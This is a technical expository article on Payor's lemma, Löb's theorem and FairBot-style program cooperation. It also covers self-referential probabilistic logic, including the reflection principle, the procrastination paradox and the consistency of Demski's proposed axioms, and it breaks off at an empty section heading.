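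With the original rules, F ↔ □O and O ↔ □F, the same method never reaches a contradiction on its own. If F is false at w₀, then O is false at some w₁, F is false at some w₂, and so on. The 2026 post adds the self-referring sentence from Löb's proof, which produces a contradiction four worlds deep.

The difference in depth comes from what each proof assumes about which worlds are visible from which. Inner necessitation corresponds to the condition that any world visible from a visible world is itself visible. Löb's theorem also requires that no chain of visible worlds continue forever. The argument for Payor's rule needs neither condition. Two original FairBots could both defect without contradiction at a world from which only that world is visible, but two of Payor's FairBots could not.

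### Why it is the original FairBot

In July 2026, a follow-up post stated in its title that the "Payorian FairBot" was "just the original FairBot". *Is there only one FairBot?* outlines a proof in which one substitutes □O for F in Payor's rule and checks that the result is a theorem of provability logic. Another theorem of that logic guarantees that any two sentences satisfying such a rule are equivalent. A longer but more elementary proof treats the two directions separately and shows where Löb's theorem is used.

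First assume Payor's rule, ⊢ F ↔ □(□F → O).

1. ⊢ □O → □(□F → O), because O implies □F → O.
2. ⊢ □O → F, from line 1 and the rule.
3. ⊢ F → □□(□F → O), from the rule by inner necessitation.
4. ⊢ F → □F, from line 3 and the rule.
5. ⊢ F → □□F, from line 4 by inner necessitation.
6. ⊢ F → □O, by distributivity from the rule and line 5.

Lines 2 and 6 together are the original rule, F ↔ □O. Payor gave a compressed version of this argument in a comment under Critch's post. It uses inner necessitation but not Löb's theorem.

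Line 6 also makes Payor's FairBot unexploitable if the proof system is sound. When the player cooperates, there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, so by soundness the opponent does. Deriving this inside PA requires inner necessitation, but necessitation is enough to show it from outside. If the player cooperates, it has found a proof of □F → O. PA can verify that proof and conclude F, so □F is true. By soundness □F → O is also true, so O follows.

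Now assume the original rule, ⊢ F ↔ □O.

1. ⊢ F → □(□F → O), because F gives □O and O implies □F → O.
2. ⊢ □O → □F, because □O gives □□O by inner necessitation, and □□O gives □F by the rule.
3. ⊢ □(□F → O) → □(□O → O), from line 2.
4. ⊢ □(□O → O) → □O, which is Löb's theorem, proved within PA.
5. ⊢ □(□F → O) → F, from lines 3 and 4 and the rule.

Lines 1 and 5 give Payor's rule, and only line 4 uses Löb's theorem. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* acknowledges that the new description makes the reasoning easy to follow, but that proving it describes the same player still requires the theorem. So in PA, Payor's FairBot achieves nothing that FairBot couldn't.

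Where Löb's theorem fails, the two rules can lead to different outcomes. If □x again means "x is true", the original rule becomes F ↔ O, which holds when both players defect. Payor's rule becomes F ↔ (F → O), which holds only if both cooperate. Demski expects the link between the two approaches to fail for probabilities for the same reason (*Comparing Payor & Löb*, 2025).

Both directions of the proof also use inner necessitation, which can fail even where Löb's theorem holds. *Cyclic Henkin Logic* (2021) studies notions of provability for which this happens. Under these notions, sentences that satisfy the same rule are still equivalent, but this doesn't make two different rules equivalent.

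Even in PA, a program can cooperate with itself and be unexploitable without being equivalent to FairBot. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* gives the rule F ↔ □□O, under which the player cooperates exactly when it is provable that the opponent's cooperation is provable. Two such programs cooperate by Löb's theorem, and soundness, applied twice, makes them unexploitable. But PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against this program. To cooperate, PrudentBot would need a proof in PA+1 that the program defects against DefectBot, which would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency.

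Payor's approach also does not remove the difficulty of proving that searches fail. In the discussion under the March 2026 post, a blogger proposed a PrudentBot that mentions no third program. It cooperates if PA proves both "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and "if I provably defect, my opponent defects". Against FairBot, the second statement means that PA never proves both that the bot cooperates and that it defects. This is the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove, so the search fails and both programs defect. The blogger considered this apparently fatal.

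### Adding proof budgets

Payor named limits on proof length as the next step. The lemma itself adapts easily. Let the inner □ allow a characters and the outer □ allow b characters, where both limits grow with k, and suppose one proof covers the assumption for all k:

⊢ ∀k (□_b(□_a x → x) → x).

Line 2 of the lemma's proof adds a short step to a proof of x, so the outer limit b must exceed the inner limit a by at least c lg k. Line 5 requires a proof of line 4 with at most b characters, which exists for large k for the same reason as in the bounded Löb theorem. In a comment under his 2023 post, Critch sketches a similar version with a "short" inner proof and a "long" outer one, but says he hasn't worked out the lengths precisely.

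A long outer search can make an individual player exploitable. Payor's reply to the worry about missing proofs doesn't carry over, because PA can prove that a search limited to a characters fails. Suppose a player with the rule F ↔ □_b(□_a F → O) faces DefectBot. No proof of F has at most a characters, and if b is large enough, the player can prove this. It has then proved □_a F → O, so it cooperates with a defector. F does have a proof, but it is longer than a characters.

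To rule this out, the inner limit must be large enough for a proof that the player cooperates. If the player has found a proof of i characters, this second proof takes about E(i) characters, because it has to check the first. So this guarantee requires the inner limit to be larger than the outer one, while the proof of cooperation requires it to be smaller.

Another of Payor's comments suggests a solution. His player cooperates if, for some i up to k, it finds a proof of at most i characters that □_(i + C) F → O, where C is a constant. The inner limit then depends on the proof the player finds. A constant C is probably too small in PA, where the check takes up to E(i) characters. If we replace i + C with h(i), a function somewhat larger than E(i), the player is unexploitable as long as the proof system is sound, because the proof of its own cooperation fits within h(i).

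Two such players with the same k should also cooperate. If F has a proof of at most h(i) characters, one more step turns it into a proof that the player doesn't betray the opponent. If this longer proof has at most k characters, the opponent finds it and cooperates. This argument is a proof of □_h(i) F → O with about c lg k characters, so i can be about c lg k. Then k must be larger than about h(c lg k), which is close to the growth condition in the bounded Löb theorem. Payor's lemma would simplify the proof, but the necessary budget would still depend on how long it takes to check proofs.

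This is an outline, not a theorem with explicit constants. Payor claims without proof that two players of the kind he describes cooperate once their limits are large enough. No post listed on LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page, last edited in May 2026, has a title that mentions a bounded version, and the theorem that Duclaux and colleagues checked in Lean is a version of Löb's theorem.

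## Probabilistic logic that can describe its own probabilities

An agent that can't prove its opponent will cooperate may still consider cooperation 95% likely. To reason from such beliefs, it needs probabilities for mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, just as PA can describe its own proofs. A sentence can then refer to its own probability, which leads to a version of the liar paradox. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, all of whom also worked on the 2014 FairBot paper, found a way around the paradox in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013).

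### Coherent probabilities for every sentence

Let P assign a number to every sentence of a language that includes arithmetic. P is *coherent* if, for every sentence x, P(x) is the probability that x is true in a model drawn from one fixed probability distribution. A model is a structure in which a set of axioms holds. If PA's axioms hold in all the models, every theorem of PA has probability 1 and every sentence that PA refutes has probability 0. A sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes can have a probability in between.

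There is an equivalent definition that doesn't mention models. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, an informal exposition of the paper, lists three rules:

- P(x) = P(x ∧ y) + P(x ∧ ¬y).
- P(x) = 1 if x is a tautology.
- P(x) = 0 if x is a contradiction.

Readers of the walkthrough found that they couldn't derive P(x ∧ y) = P(y ∧ x) from these rules, although the proof needs it. Requiring logically equivalent sentences to have the same probability fixes this.

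To turn a P that satisfies the rules back into a probability distribution over models, we go through a list of all sentences and randomly add either x or ¬x to a theory, using the probability of x given the earlier choices. The resulting theory is consistent and contains either x or ¬x for every sentence x, so it has a model. The probability that the theory contains x is P(x).

### Why exact self-knowledge is contradictory

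Now add a symbol for P to the language. In what follows, P(x) is the actual probability of x, and P('x') is the symbol applied to x inside a sentence. Coherence alone doesn't connect the two. A coherent P could assign probability 1 to x and probability 0 to the sentence "P('x') = 1". To rule this out, we might require exact self-knowledge, for all sentences x and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(x) < b if and only if P(a < P('x') < b) = 1.

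No coherent P can satisfy this. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "P('G') < 1".

- If P(G) is below 1, exact self-knowledge gives "P('G') < 1" probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.
- If P(G) = 1, the equivalent sentence "P('G') < 1" also has probability 1. By exact self-knowledge in the other direction, P(G) is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

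Alfred Tarski used the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", to show that a language like that of arithmetic cannot define its own truth. One response is a hierarchy of languages, in which each language can describe only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects that this rules out many ordinary statements, such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something", which refers to all of Billy's beliefs. People can also refer to their own beliefs by accident. In another of her examples, a candidate says that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today, unaware that he will win the election.

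### The reflection principle

Christiano and colleagues keep only one direction of exact self-knowledge. Their *reflection principle* is that, for all sentences x of the extended language and all rational a and b,

if a < P(x) < b, then P(a < P('x') < b) = 1.

In the other direction, P(a < P('x') < b) = 1 now implies only a ≤ P(x) ≤ b. If P(x) were above b, the reflection principle would give "P('x') > b" probability 1, and a coherent P can't assign probability 1 to two incompatible sentences. But P(x) can equal b without contradiction, because the principle then requires P only to assign probability 1 to P('x') lying in any given open interval around b, so P can be uncertain which side of b P('x') is on.

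With closed intervals, a and b could both equal P(x), so P would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that x has exactly that probability. If P(G) were 1, P would then assign probability 1 to "P('G') = 1" and therefore probability 0 to G.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, his 2013 announcement of the result, Yudkowsky gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call this statement H. If P(H) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to "P('H') < 0.3", and therefore to H. If P(H) were above 0.3, H would have probability 0. So P(H) must be exactly 0.3. P then assigns probability 1 to P(H) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower bounds around 0.3. But it is uncertain about which side of 0.3 the value falls on, assigning probability 0.3 to P(H) being below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or more. In the discussion, one of the paper's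 authors compares this limitation to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) organized the workshop where the four worked on the idea. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash also used to prove that games have equilibria. Let S be the set of coherent assignments for the extended language that give PA's axioms probability 1. We can treat each assignment as a point with infinitely many coordinates, one for each sentence.

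For each Q in S, let f(Q) be the set of assignments in S that correctly describe Q's values. That is, R belongs to f(Q) if R(a < P('x') < b) = 1 whenever a < Q(x) < b. An assignment Q satisfies the reflection principle exactly when Q belongs to f(Q). The version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions guarantees that such a Q exists if four conditions hold:

- S is nonempty, convex and compact. It is convex because a mixture of two coherent assignments, such as 40% of one and 60% of the other, is also coherent. It is compact because every coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and a limit of coherent assignments is coherent.
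- f(Q) is never empty. Take the ordinary numbers as a model and let the symbol P stand for Q. Every sentence to which f(Q) requires probability 1 is then true. The assignment that gives 1 to all sentences true in this model and 0 to the rest therefore belongs to f(Q).
- f(Q) is convex. If two assignments give a sentence probability 1, so does any mixture of them.
- f has a closed graph. Suppose Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and R₁, R₂, … approach R, with each Rₙ in f(Qₙ). We need to show that R is in f(Q). If a < Q(x) < b, then a < Qₙ(x) < b for all large enough n, because the inequalities are strict. For those n, Rₙ gives "a < P('x') < b" probability 1, so R does too.

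The last condition fails for closed intervals, as H illustrates. Every R in f(Q) has R(H) = 1 if Q(H) is below 0.3, and R(H) = 0 if Q(H) is above 0.3. With open intervals, R(H) can take any value from 0 to 1 when Q(H) = 0.3, so the graph of R(H) against Q(H) drops from 1 to 0 along a vertical line and crosses the diagonal R(H) = Q(H) at 0.3. With closed intervals, R(H) would have to be 0 when Q(H) = 0.3, so the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal.

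A reader noticed that the first draft stated the theorem only for sentences without the symbol P. That version is trivial because an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 can satisfy it. The proof did cover the extended language, and the authors had only left out a prime mark. Because of sentences like H, the full theorem requires probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

### A false sentence with probability 1

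The first half of the argument against exact self-knowledge still applies to G, so P(G) = 1. But G is equivalent to "P('G') < 1", which is false for the actual assignment P. P therefore assigns probability 1 to a false sentence. FairBot cannot be exploited because a sound system proves nothing false, but an agent that acts on P lacks this protection even when it is certain.

P is still coherent. By the reflection principle, P assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1" and, for every n, to "P('G') > 1 − 1/n". No ordinary number satisfies all of these conditions. But in a nonstandard model, P('G') can be below 1 by less than any ordinary positive fraction, so P can assign all its probability to such models.

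This also affects how P treats statements of the form "there is an n such that …". If P('G') is below 1, it must be at most 1 − 1/n for some n. P therefore assigns probability 1 to the existence of such an n, but probability 0 to each particular n. The *Gaifman condition* requires the probability that some n has a property to equal the limit, as k grows, of the probability that one of the numbers from 0 to k has it. Campbell-Moore points out that the assignments of Christiano and colleagues badly violate this condition, because the first probability is 1 and the limit is 0.

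### No program can compute it

Yudkowsky noted that the existence proof doesn't show how to calculate P. No program can calculate a coherent P that gives PA's axioms probability 1, even without the reflection principle. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, explains why. Suppose a program could calculate P(x) to any desired precision. For each x, we could run it until it ruled out either 0 or 1 as the value of P(x). If it ruled out 0, PA doesn't refute x, and if it ruled out 1, PA doesn't prove x. This test would always stop and correctly give one of these two answers.

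No such test exists, which we can show with a program D that uses quining to refer to itself. D applies the test to the sentence "D outputs 1". D halts, so PA proves what it outputs. If the test returns that PA doesn't refute the sentence, D outputs 0, so PA does refute it. If the test returns that PA doesn't prove the sentence, D outputs 1, so PA does prove it. The test is wrong in both cases.

With a halting oracle, we can compute a coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle for its own definition. Equivalently, an ordinary program can produce guesses that approach P(x), but in general we can't tell how close they are. The construction first searches for a PA proof that P does not behave in some finitely specified way. If it finds such a proof, it makes P behave that way. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists, and the construction goes on to find a fixed point like the one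 in Kakutani's theorem. The drawback is that PA can prove very little about P. One commenter wasn't worried, since an agent could instead learn about its own probabilities from observation.

### Knowing the values but not the rules

P assigns probability 1 to correct bounds on each of its values, but it can't also be confident that it obeys the rules in general. Let R now be the sentence "P is coherent, and for all x, a and b, if a < P('x') < b, then 'a < P('x') < b' has probability 1". *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* shows that no coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle can give R a positive probability. The sentence G provides a short proof:

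1. PA proves that if R holds and P('G') is below 1, then "P('G') < 1" has probability 1. This is the reflection part of R.
2. Under the same assumptions, G has probability 1 as well, because R includes coherence and G is equivalent to "P('G') < 1". This contradicts P('G') being below 1.
3. PA therefore proves that R implies ¬G.
4. P(G) = 1, so P(¬G) = 0, and hence P(R) = 0.

P thus gives a true sentence probability 0. The post grew out of an attempt to build a logic that starts with a small positive probability for its own reflection principle and becomes more confident through repeated updating. This result rules out such a logic. According to the post, which omits the proof, P can still assign probability 1 to its own coherence.

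A commenter under the post considers a less precise rule, that if P('x') is between a and b, then P assigns probability above 1 − ε to P('x') being in the same interval widened by ε at each end. Under the reflection principle, each case of this rule has probability 1. An agent would want to know the rule for all sentences at once, but the commenter recalls that Christiano had a proof that this is impossible for small ε, though not how the proof went. Similarly, for each k, PA proves that no proof of 0 = 1 has at most k characters, but it does not prove this for all k at once.

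### An infinite line of agents

Yudkowsky hoped the logic would help with a problem about AI systems that build successors. Because of Löb's theorem, a system can prove that its successor's conclusions are true only if the successor uses a weaker proof system, so the proof systems would get weaker with each generation. With probabilistic logic, every system might be able to trust the same P.

Benja Fallenstein showed that this kind of trust can fail in the procrastination paradox. Suppose one agent in an endless line, numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., has to press a button. All the agents use the same P, and each presses the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. Let Eₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Then agent n presses if and only if P(Eₙ) is below 1.

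1. Suppose P(Eₙ) is below 1 for some n.
2. Then P(Eₙ₊₁) is below 1, because Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ.
3. By the reflection principle, P assigns probability 1 to "P('Eₙ₊₁') < 1", which means that agent n + 1 presses the button.
4. Eₙ therefore has probability 1, which contradicts line 1.

So P(Eₙ) = 1 for every n, and nobody presses the button. Each agent is certain that a later one will.

Agents that rely on proofs face a related limit. Yudkowsky wrote up a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong after a workshop in December 2013. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves that the next theory is sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. In such a model, the button can be pressed at a nonstandard time, later than every ordinary time.

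*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same failure with *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about the probable outputs of programs that can consult the same device. Some readers doubted that the paradox matters, since any real line of agents has a last one, which knows nobody comes after it and presses the button. Others replied that a person can see at once that relying on later agents won't get the button pressed, even in the infinite case, and that a good theory of reasoning should capture this. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which very late actions make little difference. For example, if a press is worth 10% less with each agent that passes, the first agent does better to press the button than to leave it to a later agent.

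### How philosophers resolve the paradox

Philosophers have studied the same conflict as a question about rational belief. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from Hilary Greaves. Alice can't hide her level of confidence from her insecure boss, who will promote her if and only if her probability of getting the promotion is below 1/2. If she knows this and knows her own probabilities exactly, she can't coherently assign the promotion any probability. If she assigns a value below 1/2, she can be certain she will get it, and if she assigns 1/2 or more, she can be certain she won't.

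Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that a rational person in Alice's position should not believe the boss's rule. Campbell-Moore points out that this answer isn't available for the sentence π, because PA proves that π is equivalent to "P('π') < 1/2". Christiano and colleagues instead give up exact self-knowledge, and π gets probability 1/2.

Hannes Leitgeb's approach revises probabilities in stages. In a version that Campbell-Moore develops from his idea, the probability of a sentence at each stage is the fraction of earlier stages at which it was true. If π is true at the first stage, its probability becomes 1, which makes it false at the second. Its probability is then 1/2, so it is false at the third stage too. The probability falls to 1/3, which makes π true again at the fourth. π keeps switching between true and false while its probability approaches 1/2. This approach keeps classical logic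 and ordinary probability theory, but the revisions continue past every finite stage, and it is hard to say which stage, if any, is correct.

Michael Caie questions whether rational beliefs have to be coherent. A common argument for coherence is that it makes beliefs more accurate, but this argument can fail when beliefs affect what is true, as Alice's do. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by adding the squared distances between Alice's probabilities and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If Alice assigns 1/2 to both π and ¬π, she makes π false, and her inaccuracy is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If she assigns 1/2 to π and 1 to ¬π, π is still false, but her inaccuracy is only 1/4. No coherent beliefs about the two sentences have an inaccuracy below 1/2, so these incoherent beliefs are more accurate than any coherent ones.

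Campbell-Moore rejects this way of judging beliefs. She shows that it can also require negative probabilities, or different probabilities for logically equivalent sentences, and that its results depend on how one measures inaccuracy. She suggests that agents should instead judge the accuracy of possible beliefs using the beliefs they already have. A related argument for coherence is that incoherent agents accept bets that are sure to lose them money. She replies that agents shouldn't always bet according to their probabilities.

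Her own solution extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which the liar sentence is neither true nor false. She assigns some sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single value. She also restates the principle of self-knowledge so that if it is *true* that P('x') is at least a, then P assigns probability 1 to that fact. When a sentence about P's values is neither true nor false, the principle doesn't apply, which avoids the contradiction. Her theory can also satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition, which the constructions of Leitgeb and of Christiano and colleagues violate. In return, she gives up some of the usual laws of probability. For example, if λ is the liar sentence, "λ or not λ" no longer has probability 1.

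Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about such sentences.

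## Cooperation from probable belief instead of proof

A FairBot that can't prove its opponent will cooperate could still cooperate if it is confident that its opponent will. For a fixed t between 0 and 1, let B_t x stand for "P('x') > t", the sentence that x has a probability above t. This is also called *p-belief*. A threshold FairBot cooperates if and only if it assigns a probability above t to its opponent's cooperation. If two copies use the same P and x is the sentence that they cooperate, then x ↔ B_t x. For two copies of the original FairBot, x ↔ □x instead, so x is provable by Löb's theorem. The theorem fails for B_t, so two threshold FairBots are not guaranteed to cooperate.

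### Why Löb's theorem fails for belief

Löb's proof uses distributivity, which threshold belief lacks. Suppose a and a → b both have probabilities above 90%. Each is false with a probability below 10%, so b must have a probability above 80%, but not necessarily above 90%. For example, let a and b both be true with probability 82%, let only a be true with probability 9%, and let both be false otherwise. Then a and a → b each have probability 91%, but b has only 82%. Abram Demski calculates in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) that one use of distributivity lowers the threshold from t to 2t − 1.

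Starting from beliefs very close to certainty makes the losses small, but Löb's proof works only if there is no loss. Suppose its self-referring sentence ψ is equivalent to "if ψ has probability at least 0.9, then x". An agent that knows its own probabilities only approximately loses a little precision during the proof, so it might prove only "if ψ has probability at least 0.91, then x". This is weaker than ψ, so the agent cannot conclude ψ, as the original proof does.

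A counterexample shows that no other proof could succeed either. Let F be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and suppose the system can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1.

1. ⊢ ¬F, because F is a contradiction.
2. ⊢ P('¬F') = 1, by necessitation.
3. ⊢ P('F') = 0, from line 2.
4. ⊢ ¬B_t F, from line 3.
5. ⊢ B_t F → F, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false.

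If Löb's theorem held for B_t, line 5 would give ⊢ F. With □ in place of B_t, line 4 would be the statement that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. But a system can prove that it gives contradictions a low probability. The argument works for every sentence the system refutes, and it needs only a proof that P('F') is at most t, so the system only has to know the rules of probability approximately.

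The blog post *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) came from an attempt to prove a probabilistic Löb's theorem for the 2013 logic of Christiano and colleagues. For an arbitrary sentence θ, it uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a positive probability, then θ has probability 1". The post derives that the actual values of the logic's probability function P satisfy this condition, which looks like a proof of L. But if P(θ) is below 1, P(L) must be 0. By the reflection principle, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(θ) is below 1. If P(L) were positive, P would also assign probability 1 to the statement that P(L) is positive, and therefore to L being false, which is a contradiction. P can't assign probability 1 to L's condition, even though the condition holds, because it would then have to assign probability 1 to P(L) being exactly 0.

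### What an agent gains and loses

Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic beliefs, which allows an agent to trust itself. PA, by contrast, proves "if x has a proof, then x" only when it already proves x. *Comparing Payor & Löb* calls □x → x "reliability" and □(□x → x) "trust". Trust in x is equivalent to belief in x when □ means provability, but not when it means probable belief, since someone who considers x very unlikely can still be confident that their opinion about x is accurate.

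The 2013 logic also guarantees that if P assigns any positive probability to "P('x') ≥ a", then P(x) is at least a. Otherwise P(x) would be below a, and by the reflection principle P would assign probability 1 to that. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* calls this an "anti-Löb" principle. The corresponding principle for proofs, □□x → □x, is true if PA is sound, but PA can't prove it for every x.

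The drawback is that cooperation now depends on the beliefs the agents happen to have. Two threshold FairBots satisfy x ↔ B_t x. If P(x) is above t, the reflection principle gives B_t x probability 1, so P(x) = 1. If P(x) is below t, B_t x has probability 0, so P(x) = 0. The same post concludes that P(x) must be 0, t or 1, and finds no obvious way to narrow down these values.

The reflection principle allows all three values, as we can show by adapting the existence proof for P. We restrict the set S from that proof to the assignments Q with Q(x) = 1. In the model where the symbol P stands for such a Q, x is true because Q(x) is above t. The assignment that follows this model also gives x probability 1, so the fixed-point theorem applies to the smaller set as before. The same argument works for 0, but for t it needs nonstandard models in which P('x') exceeds t by less than any ordinary fraction.

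If P(x) = 1, both programs cooperate, and if P(x) = 0, both defect. Either belief makes itself true. If P(x) = t, both defect because cooperation requires a probability above t, even though each assigns cooperation a high probability when t is high. Löb's theorem rules out defection between two ordinary FairBots, but no such theorem rules it out when programs act on probabilistic beliefs.

### Payor's lemma with probabilities

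Demski had seen the failure of Löb's theorem as dashing hopes for a probabilistic version of Löbian cooperation. After Critch published Payor's lemma, he found that a version for threshold belief follows from two axioms:

- If ⊢ a, then ⊢ P('a') = 1.
- If ⊢ a → b, then ⊢ P('a') ≤ P('b').

The first gives necessitation: if ⊢ x, then ⊢ B_t x, because t is below 1. The second gives *weak distributivity*: if ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ B_t x → B_t y. The threshold stays at t because a proved implication makes y at least as probable as x. Ordinary distributivity would also have to cover implications that are merely probable, and for those the threshold drops.

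The lemma is that if ⊢ B_t(B_t x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. Payor's proof still works with B_t in place of □. The original proof uses distributivity only in its second line, which becomes ⊢ B_t x → B_t(B_t x → x). Weak distributivity is enough for this line because x → (B_t x → x) is a tautology. The other lines need only necessitation and ordinary logic.

Demski warned that he hadn't convinced himself that the axioms were reasonable. They require the system to know some of the rules that P obeys, while the 2013 paper was about P's knowledge of its own values.

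### A test case

Demski's post doesn't apply the lemma to a particular program, and the following calculation is not from the literature. Consider two copies of a program for which x ↔ B_t(B_t x → x), where x again means that they cooperate. Each cooperates if it is confident that being confident in their cooperation implies that they cooperate. Under Demski's axioms, the lemma immediately gives ⊢ x. The 2013 logic guarantees only that P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle, so we have to check whether this is enough. Let y be the sentence B_t x → x, so that x ↔ B_t y.

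- Suppose P(x) is below t. Then P is certain that B_t x is false, so P(y) = 1. By the reflection principle, P is certain of B_t y and hence of x, which contradicts P(x) being below t.
- Suppose P(x) is above t. Since x implies y, P(y) is above t too. P is then certain of B_t y, so P(x) = 1.
- Suppose P(x) = t. Then P(y) is at least t. It can't be above t, because P(x) would then be 1. So P(y) = t as well.

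The new rule excludes P(x) = 0, which the threshold FairBot's rule allowed, but still allows P(x) = t. The programs then defect, because P(y) isn't above t. For P(x) and P(y) both to equal t, P must assign probability 1 − t to P('x') being above t while P('y') is not. Such values would violate the rules of probability, because x implies y. P obeys these rules, but the reflection principle doesn't require it to assign probability 1 to the claim that it does. Nonstandard models again show that such a P exists, with P('x') and P('y') differing from t by less than any ordinary fraction.

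If P assigns probability 1 to the single sentence "P('x') ≤ P('y')", it also assigns probability 1 to "B_t x implies B_t y". Since B_t y implies x, P(y) = 1. By the reflection principle, P(B_t y) = 1, and therefore P(x) = 1. The programs actually cooperate, because P(y) is above t.

We can prove that such a P exists by requiring, in the existence proof for the 2013 logic, that every assignment in f(Q) give probability 1 to "P('a') ≤ P('b')" whenever PA proves a → b. The model in which the symbol P stands for Q meets this requirement because Q is coherent, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. So the 2013 logic can support this kind of cooperation, but only if we choose a P that gives probability 1 to every instance of this rule.

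### The dispute over the 2013 logic

Kumar (2023) claimed in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the 2013 logic satisfies Payor's lemma without any such addition. A commenter asked how the post avoided the inconsistency that had worried Demski. Kumar answered that the 2013 logic was already known to be consistent, so a result within it should be legitimate.

The argument assumes that P(x) = 1 exactly when x is provable, which would make certainty and proof interchangeable at every step. Demski, who had mentored the project, objected that this assumption is false. The sentence G, defined as "P('G') < 1", must have probability 1 but is neither true nor provable.

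Kumar's proof of weak distributivity has a second gap. Kumar treats the case where P(x) is at most t as trivial, since B_t x is then false. But when P(x) = t, P can give B_t x a positive probability, so it need not be certain that B_t x implies B_t y. The test case above has this form. It satisfies the lemma's assumption, and the 2013 logic allows P(x) = t, so the claim fails even if we read "provable" as "certain" throughout.

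In October 2024, Kumar added a note saying that the framing was "somewhat confused" and that readers shouldn't take it literally, but stood by some of the core intuitions.

### Whether the axioms are consistent

Demski's two axioms are consistent for an uninteresting reason, which is that P could give every sentence probability 1, including contradictions. He therefore proposed adding two more:

- If ⊢ ¬a, then ⊢ P('a') = 0.
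- ⊢ P('a') + P('b') = P('a ∧ b') + P('a ∨ b').

He left open whether all four axioms are consistent together. The first axiom yields something close to the reflection principle. If the system *proves* that P('x') lies between two bounds, it also proves that P assigns probability 1 to this. This holds even for closed intervals, which the 2013 paper had to exclude. It was unclear whether requiring a proof first was enough to avoid the paradoxes.

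*Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) settles the question with a system called RKf, although the paper doesn't mention Demski. RKf includes necessitation, the rule for sums and the rule that P('¬a') = 1 − P('a'). Cieśliński and colleagues also derive that if a → b has probability 1, then b is at least as probable as a. All four of Demski's axioms therefore hold in RKf, which the paper proves consistent. The system had already appeared in a preprint dated March 2022, before Demski asked the question.

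The proof revises a set of beliefs in stages, starting from any assignment of 0s and 1s to sentences. At each later stage, a sentence has probability 1 if it was true given the previous stage's probabilities, and 0 otherwise. From the first revision on, the probabilities come from an actual model, so the rules for sums and negations hold. If a sentence is true from some stage on, the statement that it has probability 1 is true from the next stage on. A proof in the system uses necessitation only finitely many times, so each theorem eventually becomes true and stays true. A contradiction is never true, so the system can't prove one.

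The same stages illustrate the difference between the two cooperation rules. A threshold FairBot and its copy keep whatever belief about their cooperation they start with, so the axioms don't decide what they do. With the rule from the test case, even the least favorable start leads to cooperation:

| Stage | P('x') | P('y') | Is x true? | Is y true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
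| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

At first the programs expect to cooperate but do not believe y, and they defect. They then stop expecting cooperation, which makes y trivially true. Once they believe y, they cooperate, and nothing changes after that.

RKf makes P certain of every arithmetical truth that doesn't mention P, which an agent uncertain about mathematics would not want. Demski's axioms don't require this certainty, and leaving out an axiom can't make a consistent system inconsistent.

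Cieśliński and colleagues also show how little self-knowledge one can add as further axioms. For probability 1, inner necessitation would be the axiom that if P('x') = 1, then "P('x') = 1" has probability 1. It leads to a contradiction through G, which is equivalent to "P('G') < 1":

1. If P('G') = 1, then "P('G') = 1" has probability 1, by the axiom.
2. That sentence implies ¬G, so ¬G has probability 1 as well.
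3. G and ¬G can't both have probability 1, so P('G') is below 1. This proves G.
4. By necessitation, P('G') = 1, which contradicts line 3.

One case of the reflection principle says that if P('x') is below 1, then P is certain of this. As an axiom, it is also inconsistent with RKf. A particular P can satisfy the reflection principle and know the rules of probability, as in the test case, but the system can't have both as axioms. Payor's lemma needs neither axiom, and it needs necessitation only as a rule. Adding even the general statement "whatever this system proves has probability 1" would make the system inconsistent.

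Cieśliński and colleagues also consider a stronger system, in which P obeys a rule like the Gaifman condition. This system is consistent, but it proves that some number has a certain property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks the property. They regard this as almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend RKf as the basic theory. LessWrong's entry on Payor's lemma still describes a probabilistic generalization as something that might be possible.

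### Agents with different thresholds

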